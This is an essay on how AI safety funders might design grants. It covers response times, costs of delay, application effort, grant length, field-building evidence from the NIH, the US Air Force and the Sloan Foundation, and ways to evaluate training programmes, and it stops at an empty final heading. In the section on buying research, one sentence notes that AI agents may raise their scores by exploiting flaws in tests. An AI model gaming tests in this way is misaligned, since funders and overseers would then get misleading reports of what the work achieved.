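BlueDot's Rapid Grants go up to $20,000, and the application form takes about 15 minutes. Its larger grants take longer, 12 days on average for career transitions and about four weeks for new projects.

Stated times have slipped at several of the other funders. The Transformative AI Fund's target is already slower than its predecessor's median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal 2023). Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners more than five months after its May deadlines, though it may have told some applicants privately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its 2026 main round on 22 April and published the results 161 days later. These waits are still short compared with those at the NIH, where successful applicants typically receive their money 8 to 20 months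 after the deadline.

Small grants are quicker partly because a mistake costs less, but how soon an experienced grantmaker looks at a project seems to matter at least as much as the size of the grant. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematicians' institute in 12 days, while an applicant it doesn't know who answers its call for training programmes may wait three months for a much smaller sum.

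Average response times can also mislead applicants. If nine applicants hear back in two days and the tenth waits 32 days, the average is five days. A researcher with a job offer that expires in two weeks needs to know the longest likely wait, so funders should also publish how long it takes for nine in ten applicants to get an answer.

### What three months' delay costs

Many AI safety funders want to move quickly because they fear that transformative AI will arrive before the work is done. Suppose there is a constant yearly hazard h that the work comes too late to matter. A delay of t years then costs a share of the work's value equal to

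1 − e^(−ht).

With a hazard of 20% a year, a three-month delay loses 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%.

| Yearly hazard | Even odds of being too late within | Loss from 1 month | Loss from 3 months | Loss from 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 11% | 6.3 years | 0.9% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 1.7% | 4.9% | 18% |

Current forecasts cover this whole range. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 if it arrives this century, which corresponds to a hazard of about 3%. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system, which corresponds to a hazard of about 11%. A funder who sees an even chance of it arriving by spring 2030 should use 20%. Two funders who agree about everything else can therefore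 differ sevenfold on the value of a month.

These conversions are crude, because some safety work would still be useful after such systems arrive, and some has to be finished well before then. A constant hazard also doesn't account for fixed deadlines, such as a vote on a bill, after which advice on the bill is of little use.

Even at the 20% hazard, delay loses less value than the urgency of the debate suggests. A three-month investigation is worthwhile if it raises the expected value of the grants by a little over 5%, which seems achievable when the sums are large and the applicants are unknown. Losing applicants does more damage. If the wait also leads one in ten to take another job and abandon the project, the total loss is about 14% at the 20% hazard and 11% at the 3% hazard. A funder who expects decades of further work therefore has almost as much reason to answer quickly as one who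 expects three years, provided that slow answers do drive applicants away.

### How applying can use up a fund's value

Applicants bear another cost, the time they spend on proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant competition as a contest in which researchers bid with effort. Each researcher has an idea of scientific value v and chooses how strong a proposal, x, to write. They choose the x that gives the highest value of

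(v₀ + v) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x).

Here v₀ is the private benefit of winning, such as prestige or promotion, and η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins. The term c(v, x) is the research the applicant could have done in the time spent applying. Writing a proposal also sharpens ideas, so applicants recover a share k of this loss, and the rest is wasted.

Proposals help the funder in this model because researchers with better ideas need less effort to make a convincing case. But the winners have to write proposals so strong that the best excluded researcher wouldn't find it worthwhile to match them, and that researcher would be willing to put in effort worth nearly as much to them as a grant. When grants are scarce, the best excluded idea is almost as good as the funded ones, so the winners' effort approaches the value of their own projects.

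In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, and good ideas are rarer than poor ones. If reviewers never make mistakes and prestige plays no part, then under the model's formulas a winner with an idea of value v wastes v*² ÷ v, where v* is the value of the weakest funded idea. The waste averages about 58% of the value of the funded research when the fund can support 45% of researchers, and about 87% when it can support 5.7%.

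Gross and Bergstrom chose these values for illustration and didn't estimate them from data. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste because applicants have less reason to polish a proposal when it may not affect the result. Prestige increases the waste and can make a competition with few winners a net loss to science.

Two real cases fit the theory. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application, and researchers then spent more time on it. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two competitions a year with a single two-stage competition, and the total workload hardly changed. In both cases, applicants seem to have decided how hard to work based on the value of the grant and the number of awards, regardless of the application format.

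In AI safety, grantmaking.ai's 2026 round allows a rough calculation. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of the platform, promised decisions in weeks and grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range that large funders find hard to evaluate cheaply. The round divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. If each applicant spent 8 hours and an hour is worth $50, applying cost

581 × 8 × $50 = $232,400,

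or 23% of the money. At one hour each, the cost falls to about $29,000, or 3%. Nobody has published the hours that applicants really spent.

An average applicant could expect about $1,720 from the round ($1 million ÷ 581). If applicants' time was worth $50 an hour, 34 hours of work each would have been worth as much as the whole fund. They probably worked much less. The contest model describes established competitions where people have learned how much effort it takes to win, and this was the first round. Applicants could also reuse their work on Lightcone Commons.

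Other open calls have similar success rates. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4%.

A shorter form can still help in a new round, before applicants have learned to compete. But *Effective Altruism Grants project update* explains that an earlier funder in the same community chose short applications to save everyone time, and found that they put projects that are hard to describe briefly at a disadvantage. The funder asked for more detail only when it couldn't judge a project without it.

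When money is plentiful, a funder can also reduce the waste by making more grants. The reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 applications, but at least 58 of those projects got nothing from the round. Funding all 91 at the same average size would have taken about $2.8 million, and the applicants' time, at 8 hours each, would then have been worth 8% of the money granted instead of 23%. Gross and Bergstrom suggest other remedies, including lotteries among worthy proposals, rewards for finished research and scouting by programme staff. Coefficient's active grantmaking is already a form of scouting, with the same drawback for outsiders.

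### Longer grants and bolder research

The long terms at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute came with several other benefits, so the effect of length alone is unclear. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate it by asking 4,175 American professors to consider a hypothetical grant. They randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from 2 to 10 years. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list that included riskier projects, faster work and new directions.

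Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but made little difference to untenured ones. Doubling the length raised willingness by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. It also made professors overall about 4 points less likely to choose to work faster. Larger grants shifted professors towards expanding current projects and away from new directions. With realistic changes in length or size of 15% to 30%, all of these effects were only one or two points.

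The professors also cared much more about money than time. On average, they would have given up about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant for an extra year. The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and only 3% of professors completed it, although Myers and Tham found that those who did were similar to the rest in funding and publications.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that longer grants would lead untenured AI safety researchers to take more risks, but grants paid only about 16% of the surveyed professors' salaries. An extra year of funding extends a professor's project, but it also keeps an independent researcher employed, which may provide part of the security that tenure gives a professor. The survey can't establish whether that would be enough to change the risks independent researchers take.

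The stronger argument for longer grants is that every renewal creates another chance of a funding gap. Suppose one renewal in five leads to a gap, which is roughly the NIH rate among grants it did renew, and that the risks are independent. Over three years, someone on one-year grants faces two renewals and a 36% chance of at least one gap. Someone on six-month grants faces five renewals and a 67% chance. Someone on a single three-year grant faces no renewal until the grant ends.

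Short grants can undo much of the benefit of fast decisions. BlueDot offers to introduce recipients of its 6- to 12-month Seed Grants to Coefficient and Longview for further money. If the next funder takes three months to decide, someone on a six-month grant has to apply halfway through, with few results to show. They will spend part of the remaining time looking for other work in case they are rejected.

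Making every first grant long would be risky with newcomers. Funders could instead make a small grant within days and decide on renewal at least three months before the money runs out, so that a grantee who is turned down has time to find a job. The Tham results suggest that bridging money would help even with short delays, because funding gaps of one to three months did as much damage as longer ones.

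### Applications written with AI

Short forms and quick decisions work best when funders can learn something about an applicant from a page of text. AI writing tools make this harder. In the contest model, proposals help the funder choose because a strong proposal takes less effort to write when the idea is good. If a chatbot can make a poor idea sound convincing in ten minutes, much of that difference in effort disappears.

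AI tools that make proposals easier to write should also increase the number of applications. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding*, written before such tools existed, compares grant applicants to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each researcher gains by submitting more proposals, but if everyone does so, they all lose time and the total money stays the same. Until recently, the work of writing limited how many proposals each researcher could submit.

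There is little direct evidence on how widely applicants use AI to write grant applications. In *What I Learned From Reading 1,334 Grant Applications*, published in Nieman Reports, a journalism funder describes applications from unrelated people that had identical headings, phrases copied from the guidelines and no apparent purpose. According to the article, an AI detector flagged more than 200 of the 1,334 applications, or about 15%. That figure depends on the detector's accuracy. If it caught every AI-written application but also flagged 5% of the human-written ones, people would have written about 60 of 200 flagged applications.

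No comparable count seems to exist for AI safety, and a rise in applications alone wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and much of that growth came before chatbots were widely used.

Some funders now try to exclude AI-written text, as Coefficient does in Project Tailwind. This saves reading time, but it may also exclude a capable engineer who used a chatbot to correct her English. A better reason to distrust such text is that it may not reflect the applicant's own thinking. *AI and the future of funding applications*, by IVAR, a British charity that studies funding, warns that it may no longer represent what applicants know or can deliver. This matters most for grants to individuals, where the funder relies largely on the person's judgement.

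Others use AI to read the applications. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* covers the programme's first year of using AI for initial screening of applications from social entrepreneurs. It reports close agreement with human reviewers overall, but the reviewers thought only 63% of the AI's explanations for rejecting an application were clear and accurate enough to send to the applicant. Agreement with humans is also a limited test, since a well-written but empty proposal might fool both.

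If written proposals become less informative, funders will have to rely more on finished work, references and conversation. Finished work and references put many newcomers at a disadvantage, so a short call may be the fairest substitute. At grantmaking.ai, 438 applications remained after the initial screening, and a ten-minute call for each would have taken 73 hours, or about two weeks for one person. That is manageable for a $1 million round, but it would make a five-day average impossible without more staff.

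## Drawing researchers into a young field as money grows

Quick answers and short forms help people who already want to work on AI safety, but they don't produce many new researchers. If money grows much faster than the number of people able to use it, funders end up paying more for each person. Let L be the number of people in the field and w the yearly cost of funding one of them. Suppose that when w rises by 1%, L rises by ε%. If total spending, w × L, grows by a factor G, then L grows by a factor

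G^(ε/(1 + ε)).

If spending triples and ε is 2, the field roughly doubles in size and each person costs 44% more. If ε is 0.5, the field grows by only 44% and each person costs about twice as much. Nobody appears to have measured ε for AI safety, but a related estimate exists for biomedical scientists.

### The price of a change of topic

Scientists propose the topics of most NIH grants themselves. The agency also issues requests for applications, which typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists work on something different. In simplified form, a scientist in his model applies when

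W(s, p, n) > C(s),

where s is the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work, p is the money on offer, n is the number of rivals the scientist expects, W is the expected benefit of applying and C is its cost. He measured s with an algorithm that compares the medical terms in two texts and gives extra weight to rare terms that both contain. Scientists far from the topic face higher costs and apply only if p is large enough to make up for them. By looking at who applied for what, Myers could infer how much extra money offset a given loss of similarity.

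Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a small step, took about four times as much funding. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers says the step is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one against simian immunodeficiency virus. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. Money also had much less influence than similarity on who applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

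The change didn't last, either. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. That would disappoint a foundation trying to establish a permanent field, but would matter little to a funder who thinks the next four years are the most important. Targeted grants may also repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists tend to pursue them.

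The fourfold figure probably overstates the cost of moving people into technical AI safety. Biomedical scientists have spent years on specialized training and often use equipment that costs over $100,000 apiece. A machine-learning researcher can use much the same computers and code for safety work, and a recent graduate has little previous research to give up. Established academics in other fields are more like Myers's scientists, since they would leave behind a reputation as well as a laboratory.

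Myers knew of no grant meant simply to help scientists change the focus of their laboratories. AI safety funders do offer something similar. BlueDot's career transition grants of up to $200,000 may suit an engineer between jobs, but Myers's estimates suggest that this is too little to attract many professors who run laboratories.

A cheaper approach is to reduce the distance researchers have to move. If a funder describes an alignment problem in terms that economists already use, economists can apply without learning a new discipline. The two economists in the UK's Alignment Project, for example, are applying theory they already knew. In Myers's model, this raises s instead of p, and s matters far more. However, applicants may propose what they would have done anyway and add an introduction about AI. A funder can reduce this risk by asking applicants how the proposed work differs from their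 last three papers.

### When a budget doubles and then stops growing

The NIH's budget rose from $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then stayed nearly flat (The Wilson Quarterly, 2009). Universities expected the growth to continue, so they borrowed money to expand and hired scientists, many of whom depended on grants for their salaries.

Applications for the agency's standard project grant rose from about 24,240 in 1998 to 29,573 in 2003, according to The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012). The success rate fell from over 30% at the start of the doubling to 20% in 2006, and recovered only to 22.2% by 2009. The average annual budget of a grant grew from $247,000 to $388,000. Multiplying applications by success rates gives at least 7,270 awards in 1998 and about 6,080 in 2009. So the agency had far more money but made fewer of these grants a year,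 partly because each one cost more.

Applicants can suffer when a budget stops growing, even if it isn't cut. Suppose an agency awards four-year grants that each cost one unit a year, and it pays each year's costs from that year's budget. Its budget doubles over five years and then stays flat.

| Year | Budget | New grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 42 |
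| 3 | 152 | 45 |
| 4 | 174 | 48 |
| 5 | 200 | 66 |
| 6 | 200 | 42 |

In year 6 the agency has as much money as in year 5, but it can make 36% fewer new grants because it is still paying for earlier multi-year grants. If the number of applicants stays the same, the success rate also falls by 36%.

The NIH's case was worse than the example, because inflation reduced the real value of its budget. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts real spending 6.6% lower in 2007 than in 2004. It compares laboratories to companies that buy machines while demand is growing and stop once they have enough. When the growth ended, much of the harm fell on people who had trained as graduate students or postdoctoral researchers during it. Gomez Diaz's 2012 master's thesis, *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*, concludes that researchers were spending significantly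 more time writing proposals than before the doubling.

These figures can't show how much of the change the doubling caused, because there was no comparable NIH with a flat budget. But the basic cause, people making long commitments in response to short-lived growth, is also present in AI safety. A funder that sets aside the full amount of a three-year grant at the start avoids the squeeze in the table, since old grants don't draw on later budgets. Its grantees will still want renewals, though. Organizations that start on three-year grants in 2026 will need new money around 2029, probably for larger staffs than they have now. If giving has levelled off by then, renewals could leave little for newcomers. If AI share prices have fallen, some renewals may go unfunded too.

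The field would probably lose some of these people to AI companies, as it would in a funding gap. But training takes months in much of AI safety rather than most of a decade, so the number of researchers can grow or shrink faster. Before helping to start an organization that will employ fifty people, a funder should at least decide whether it expects to fund the fourth year, and tell the founder.

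### Asking for a product or leaving the topic open

A funder that wants new people also has to decide how narrowly to specify the work it will fund. The US Air Force runs competitions for early research by small firms. Traditionally, it requests a very specific product in each one, such as a coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

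*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, separately for each kind of competition. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, which made it hard for any one of them to make a favourite win. The main sample had 2,283 firms, none of which had won such an award before.

| Chance of | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
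|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside the programme | 11.4 points higher | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 12 points higher | No effect |
| A patent | 8.9 points higher | Lower, but weak evidence |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | Higher, but weak evidence |

The open awards did better although they were worth only about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for specified ones. The open competition may have attracted firms that could make better use of the money, so Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before an open one. Among these, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the specified competitions, awards also led to more patents where the topic had drawn a wider range of proposals.

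One of the researchers works for the Air Force, and the estimates have wide margins of error. The bigger obstacle to applying them elsewhere is that firms were adapting technology they were already developing for private customers, and a small award helped them show investors that a very large customer was interested. Few AI safety grantees have a product to adapt or investors to persuade. The lesson most likely to apply to AI safety is that outsiders sometimes know of useful things the funder hasn't thought to ask for.

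Myers's findings are more favourable to targeted funding, but the requests he studied were less specific. The NIH named a disease or a method and let scientists design the work, while the Air Force named an object. Howell and colleagues point out that earlier research found good effects from the US Department of Energy's calls, which cover areas as broad as geothermal energy. Together, the studies support naming a problem and leaving the solution open.

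Most calls in AI safety already do roughly that. AI Forge lists research challenges, Coefficient takes applications only under calls for particular kinds of work, and neither usually prescribes a product. But naming a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will try to solve it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient began to recruit more founders because it hadn't received good applications for many gaps it considered critical. That fits Myers's evidence that people seldom move far from their own work to answer a call.

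Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund let applicants choose their own topics, but they have much less money than the larger funders. A researcher with an unexpected idea that needs $5 million therefore has few places to apply. The larger funders could reserve a share of each funding call for topics outside the list, and have the same reviewers judge those proposals by the same criteria, as the Air Force did.

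### The Sloan Foundation and microbes in buildings

In 2004 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American science funder, set out to create a field that would study the microbes living in buildings. Few people worked on the subject, though microbiologists had new tools for studying whole communities of microbes and engineers knew how buildings handle air and water. Over 15 years the foundation spent more than $50 million to bring the two groups together. Half of its grants were for $125,000 or less, and some paid for meetings, data and software.

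*Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community* (Hicks, Coil and colleagues, 2019) compared coauthorship among roughly 400 researchers who wrote Sloan-funded papers with coauthorship among 698 researchers who published often in the same journals. Each network linked two people if they had written a paper together since 1999. The share of possible links that existed reached about 10% in the Sloan network by 2012, but stayed below about 2.5% in the comparison network. The Sloan network also ended up with fewer than five separate clusters, compared with 15 to 20 in the other.

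The programme's researchers clearly came to work together, but the comparison exaggerates Sloan's role in this. Most people got into the Sloan group by writing at least two funded papers, and people who write papers in the same programme are likely to be coauthors. The comparison authors had no particular reason to know one another, and a few were neuroscientists or news writers. The Sloan network also had only about 60% as many people, so it would be denser even if everyone in both networks had the same number of coauthors.

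The timing raises a further doubt, because Hicks and colleagues date the community's formation to about 2008–2010, after allowing for publication delay, but the number of new research grants rose sharply only in 2011. Either the early meetings and small grants were mostly responsible for forming the community, which would be good news for funders with little money, or the community was already forming when Sloan began funding it.

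Two of the evaluators had close ties to the programme. Bik, Coil and Eisen (2014), in *microBEnet*, disclose that a Sloan grant to Eisen paid for the field's online network. The evaluators commented "Not really a surprise" in microBEnet's *Network analysis of the Sloan-funded MoBE program publications* (2019). They had also hoped to measure cooperation between microbiologists and building scientists, the programme's main purpose, but only 30 of the 80 researchers they asked about their disciplines replied, and the publication data could not supply the missing information. The study doesn't cover whether the research made buildings healthier.

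The programme's timeline may be the most useful fact for AI safety. The first funded paper appeared four years after the programme began, and publications peaked in 2016, after 12 years. AI safety researchers publish faster and already have shared offices, conferences and training programmes, but a donor who starts a new subfield in 2027, such as the economics of AI control, should probably not expect a working community before the end of the decade.

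### Too few grantmakers or too few projects

Coefficient Giving believes AI safety is shorter on grantmakers than on money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them. Muehlhauser thinks one new grantmaker could plausibly direct more than $100 million in their first year.

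His post was a job advertisement, and employers have an interest in making their vacancies sound important. He also knows more than outsiders about the projects Coefficient has no time to examine, so his claim is worth considering. But part of the shortage is of people who meet Coefficient's standard. In May 2026 it extended its deadline because too few people had applied. According to a letter that a rejected applicant later posted, more than 1,500 people eventually applied. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, and Muehlhauser defends the high bar partly by arguing that managers' time is scarce too. He adds that some recruits straight from university directed a great deal of money within 18 months.

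Marcus Abramovitch, who leads Manifund's Falcon Fund, roughly estimated that 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 are full-time grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. The ratio would be 10 using Manifund's count of 140 funding staff, which includes support staff. He doubted that grantmakers were overstretched, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them.

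Another commenter, Aaron Scher, favored the opposing explanation, that few strong projects are ready for money. If he is right, extra grantmakers help only if they can create good projects by recruiting founders, and he had seen no evidence that this works well enough to justify hiring them. Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce but argues that grantmakers can find more by searching longer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many hours of searching it takes to produce one good organization.

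Coefficient could test part of this by drawing 20 projects at random from the backlog its staff haven't had time for and investigating them fully. Suppose it normally funds 30% of the projects it investigates. If about six of the 20 deserved funding, good projects would be waiting for a grantmaker. If only one did, the staff had probably picked out the good ones already, and a new grantmaker would spend most of their time on weak applications.

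That wouldn't settle whether grantmakers can create projects. Muehlhauser writes that when a strong candidate declines an offer, Coefficient often ends up with one fewer grantmaker. Coefficient could compare subjects where the chosen candidate accepted with those where the candidate declined, and ask outsiders two years later to rate the organizations that started in each. The amount of money moved would be a poor measure, because a new grantmaker with a large budget will nearly always find somewhere to spend it.

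The answer may also depend on the size of the grant. Most of the projects that reviewers endorsed at grantmaking.ai got no money from the round, so small projects can lack funding even while a fund with a billion dollars lacks founders for large ones. Hiring more people to look for founders would do little for small projects, which may need only a donor willing to rely on existing reviews.

### Buying research instead of researchers

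The funding expected in 2026 comes to about $1.3 million for each of the 1,400 people in Abramovitch's estimate. Some of it will cover later years or pay newcomers. Funders could also spend more of it on computing power and on AI agents that write code and run experiments, which would make the number of researchers less of a limit on spending.

How much less depends on what people still have to do. If agents can take over a share a of the work on a project, and checking their results takes a share c, one researcher can run

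1 / (1 − a + c)

times as many projects as before. With a = 0.8 and no checking, that is five projects. If checking takes 30% of the original time, it is two. Safety research may need a lot of checking, because an experiment that wrongly suggests a system is safe can do more harm than no experiment.

Myers's estimate would apply much less to work done by AI agents, which need no retraining to change topics and have no reputations to protect. But the person who chooses the question and judges the answer still needs to know the field, so his evidence would still apply to the people funders most need. The lesson of the NIH doubling would apply even less to agents, because a laboratory that rents computing power can stop when a grant ends without cutting short anyone's career.

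Cheap AI agents could make it harder to choose between open and specified calls. Agents are easiest to use where they can test whether they have succeeded, so they would draw money towards well-specified problems, which are not necessarily the most important. An agent may also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Grantmakers might find it easier to spend large sums, since a single investigation could end in a $10 million grant for computing. They would need enough technical knowledge to tell whether the recipient could use the computing well. The money would also go most easily to established groups, which already have experiments to run and people to check the results. AI safety could then produce far more research while drawing in hardly anyone new.

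## Judging grants without citation counts

Cheap AI agents could multiply the number of safety papers without making AI safer, so funders need a way other than counting papers to tell whether a grant worked. Metascientists usually count citations, which lets them compare thousands of grants without judging the science. For example, the evidence on golden tickets and on Howard Hughes investigators consists largely of citation counts.

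### What citations leave out

Some AI safety work collects citations. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an advertisement for the MATS training programme, the programme's fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. Their combined h-index is 37, meaning that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. Such numbers can help compare machine-learning projects, but they miss much of what AI safety funders pay for.

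A lot of AI safety work appears in forum posts, reports or software, or stays inside a company. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of 23 early grants and found very little about six of them. When he followed up on some grants, he learned that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Other grants aim to change careers or policy. 80,000 Hours describes a Coefficient grant that helped persuade a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, to start a fellowship in practical policy skills. In a good year, such a fellowship might place ten people in government and produce no papers.

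Research can also be useful by ruling out an approach. Suppose a team finds that a popular way of detecting lies in small AI models fails in large ones. Ten other groups drop the method and each save a year, but few will ever cite the result, because they never write the papers that would have cited it.

Citation counts also rise when a topic becomes fashionable, because newcomers write more papers that cite earlier work on it. In a mature field, researchers may eventually agree that a popular topic was a dead end, but AI safety has no agreed standard for deciding this. People who run training programmes have worried about crowding too. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes plans to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

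### Grading old grants

The most direct substitute for citation counts is to look up past grants and judge how they turned out. Sempere did this for the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, about two years after the money went out. He briefly searched for each grantee and compared what he found with what one might have hoped for. He left out five grants because of a conflict of interest.

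| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30–40%, but 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received about 41% of the money. If the six grants with too little information to judge had also succeeded, the share of successful grants would be 74%, so the missing information matters more than any disagreement about individual grades.

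These grades measure success against expectations, so a funder that expects little will score well. They also favour grantees whose work is easy to see. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere graded this as better than expected, but said the real question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure.

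The review also doesn't estimate what would have happened without the grants. Miles already had about $12,000 a year from supporters and might have made many of the videos anyway. Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. Experience may be a good predictor of success, but experienced people are also the most likely to have continued without the grant.

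No similar public review appears to cover the nearly 800 other grants the fund made. In global health, by contrast, the charity evaluator GiveWell reports in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that New Incentives, which makes cash payments in Nigeria, turned out about twice as cost-effective as forecast. GiveWell attributes part of the gain to a fall in the Nigerian currency, which was luck. It could work this out because it had made a numerical forecast and tracked costs. An AI safety grantmaker often can't forecast benefits that way, but could write down before each grant what an outsider should be able to see in two years, and how likely that is.

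### Following people's careers

Training programmes usually report where their former participants work. MATS, for example, advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Such figures are easy to understand, and outsiders can check much of them on professional networking sites, but they can be high even if the programme has no effect.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme with 100 places. Of these, 200 are already committed to AI safety and have an 80% chance of working in it two years later, whether or not they get in. The other 800 have a 10% chance. The programme prefers committed people and is good at spotting them.

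| Group | People | Committed | Later in AI safety, if the programme has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 100 | 90 | 73% |
| Rejected | 900 | 110 | 19% |
| Last 30 admitted | 30 | 25 | 68% |
| First 30 rejected | 30 | 24 | 66% |

The programme's true effect is zero, yet it could accurately advertise that 73% of its alumni work in AI safety, almost four times the rate among the applicants it rejected. Only comparing the last people admitted with the first rejected gives an estimate close to the true effect.

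Now suppose the programme does help, raising the chance for uncommitted people from 10% to 50%. With the same intake, it adds four people to the field, and its advertised rate rises to 77%. If it admitted 100 uncommitted people instead, it would add 40, but its rate would fall to 50%. A funder that rewards high placement rates would push the programme towards the first intake. A programme can also raise its rate by defining AI safety work broadly or by counting only the alumni who answer its survey.

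Real programmes have rarely made the comparison at the cutoff. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that none had published results for any comparison group, including rejected applicants. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. AI Safety Camp, one of the least wealthy, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. According to that assessment, people who seemed to advance a lot during the camp might have entered the field anyway, because the camp attracts people who are already interested.

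MATS has better data than most. About 2,200 people applied for its summer programme, and it made around 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). In earlier groups, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, partly because everyone admitted was already strong. So the last people to get an offer probably differ little from those on the waiting list, and comparing their careers would help show the programme's effect. Applicants also state how long they have been involved with AI safety (MATS, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*), so an evaluator could check whether the two groups were equally committed.

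One year's waiting list is too small for a precise comparison, though. If two thirds of each group ended up in AI safety, comparing 63 people with 63 others would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Pooling ten groups of that size would cut it to about 5. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people, about a quarter of the summer's applicants, who had applied before. Some rejected applicants in the comparison group will therefore join a later cohort, which will make the program's effect harder to measure.

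People who run these programmes have raised a more basic objection. An organizer of the ML4Good training camps expects the best three participants in a group of fifteen to achieve more than the other twelve combined, and a comparison at the cutoff leaves those three out. The audit's author replies that such people are also the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. There is no public evidence on who is right.

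Even a real career change may not add anyone to the field, because the person may have taken a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. An evaluator could check this by asking employers whom they would have hired instead.

Programmes also count some of the same people as successes. MATS includes Apollo Research among the organizations its alumni co-founded, and both of Apollo's founders had also attended AI Safety Camp. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder that added up their successes would count Apollo twice. In a separate count of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, 139 had done at least one other fellowship.

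### Asking grantees and experts

Funders can also ask people what would have happened without the grant. In MATS's 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme, though fewer than half of the alumni responded. The 78% also combines two answers that express different levels of confidence. If half of this group chose each answer, and "possibly" meant a 30% chance and "probably" an 80% chance, the programme would have been decisive for about 43% of respondents' publications.

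A 2025 survey of MATS alumni had 123 respondents, whose groups ranged from the first to the eighth. MATS treats the results as an upper limit because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer. The write-up is also inconsistent, since its summary gives the share of respondents in each group who work at AI safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, while its table gives 83% to 100%.

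Grantees can sincerely misjudge how well their grants worked. An article in NextBillion describes an advice service for farmers that ran a satisfaction survey alongside a randomized trial. More farmers were enthusiastic than critical, but the trial found that the service had failed in its main aim of teaching them better farming practices. AI safety grantees have a further reason to rate their grants generously, because many will ask the same funder for money again.

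Expert ratings can be less informative than they look, even when the experts have nothing to gain and so should be more reliable. MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on four qualities. A single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in these ratings, so a mentor who likes a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four groups, which could mean that quality was steady or that mentors habitually give similar marks. The mentors had also chosen these fellows themselves.

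Outside experts who read the work without knowing who paid for it would avoid that conflict, as they did in the evaluation of the NIH's Pioneer Awards. To show what the grants changed, the experts would also have to rate work by people who narrowly missed one.

### Later money

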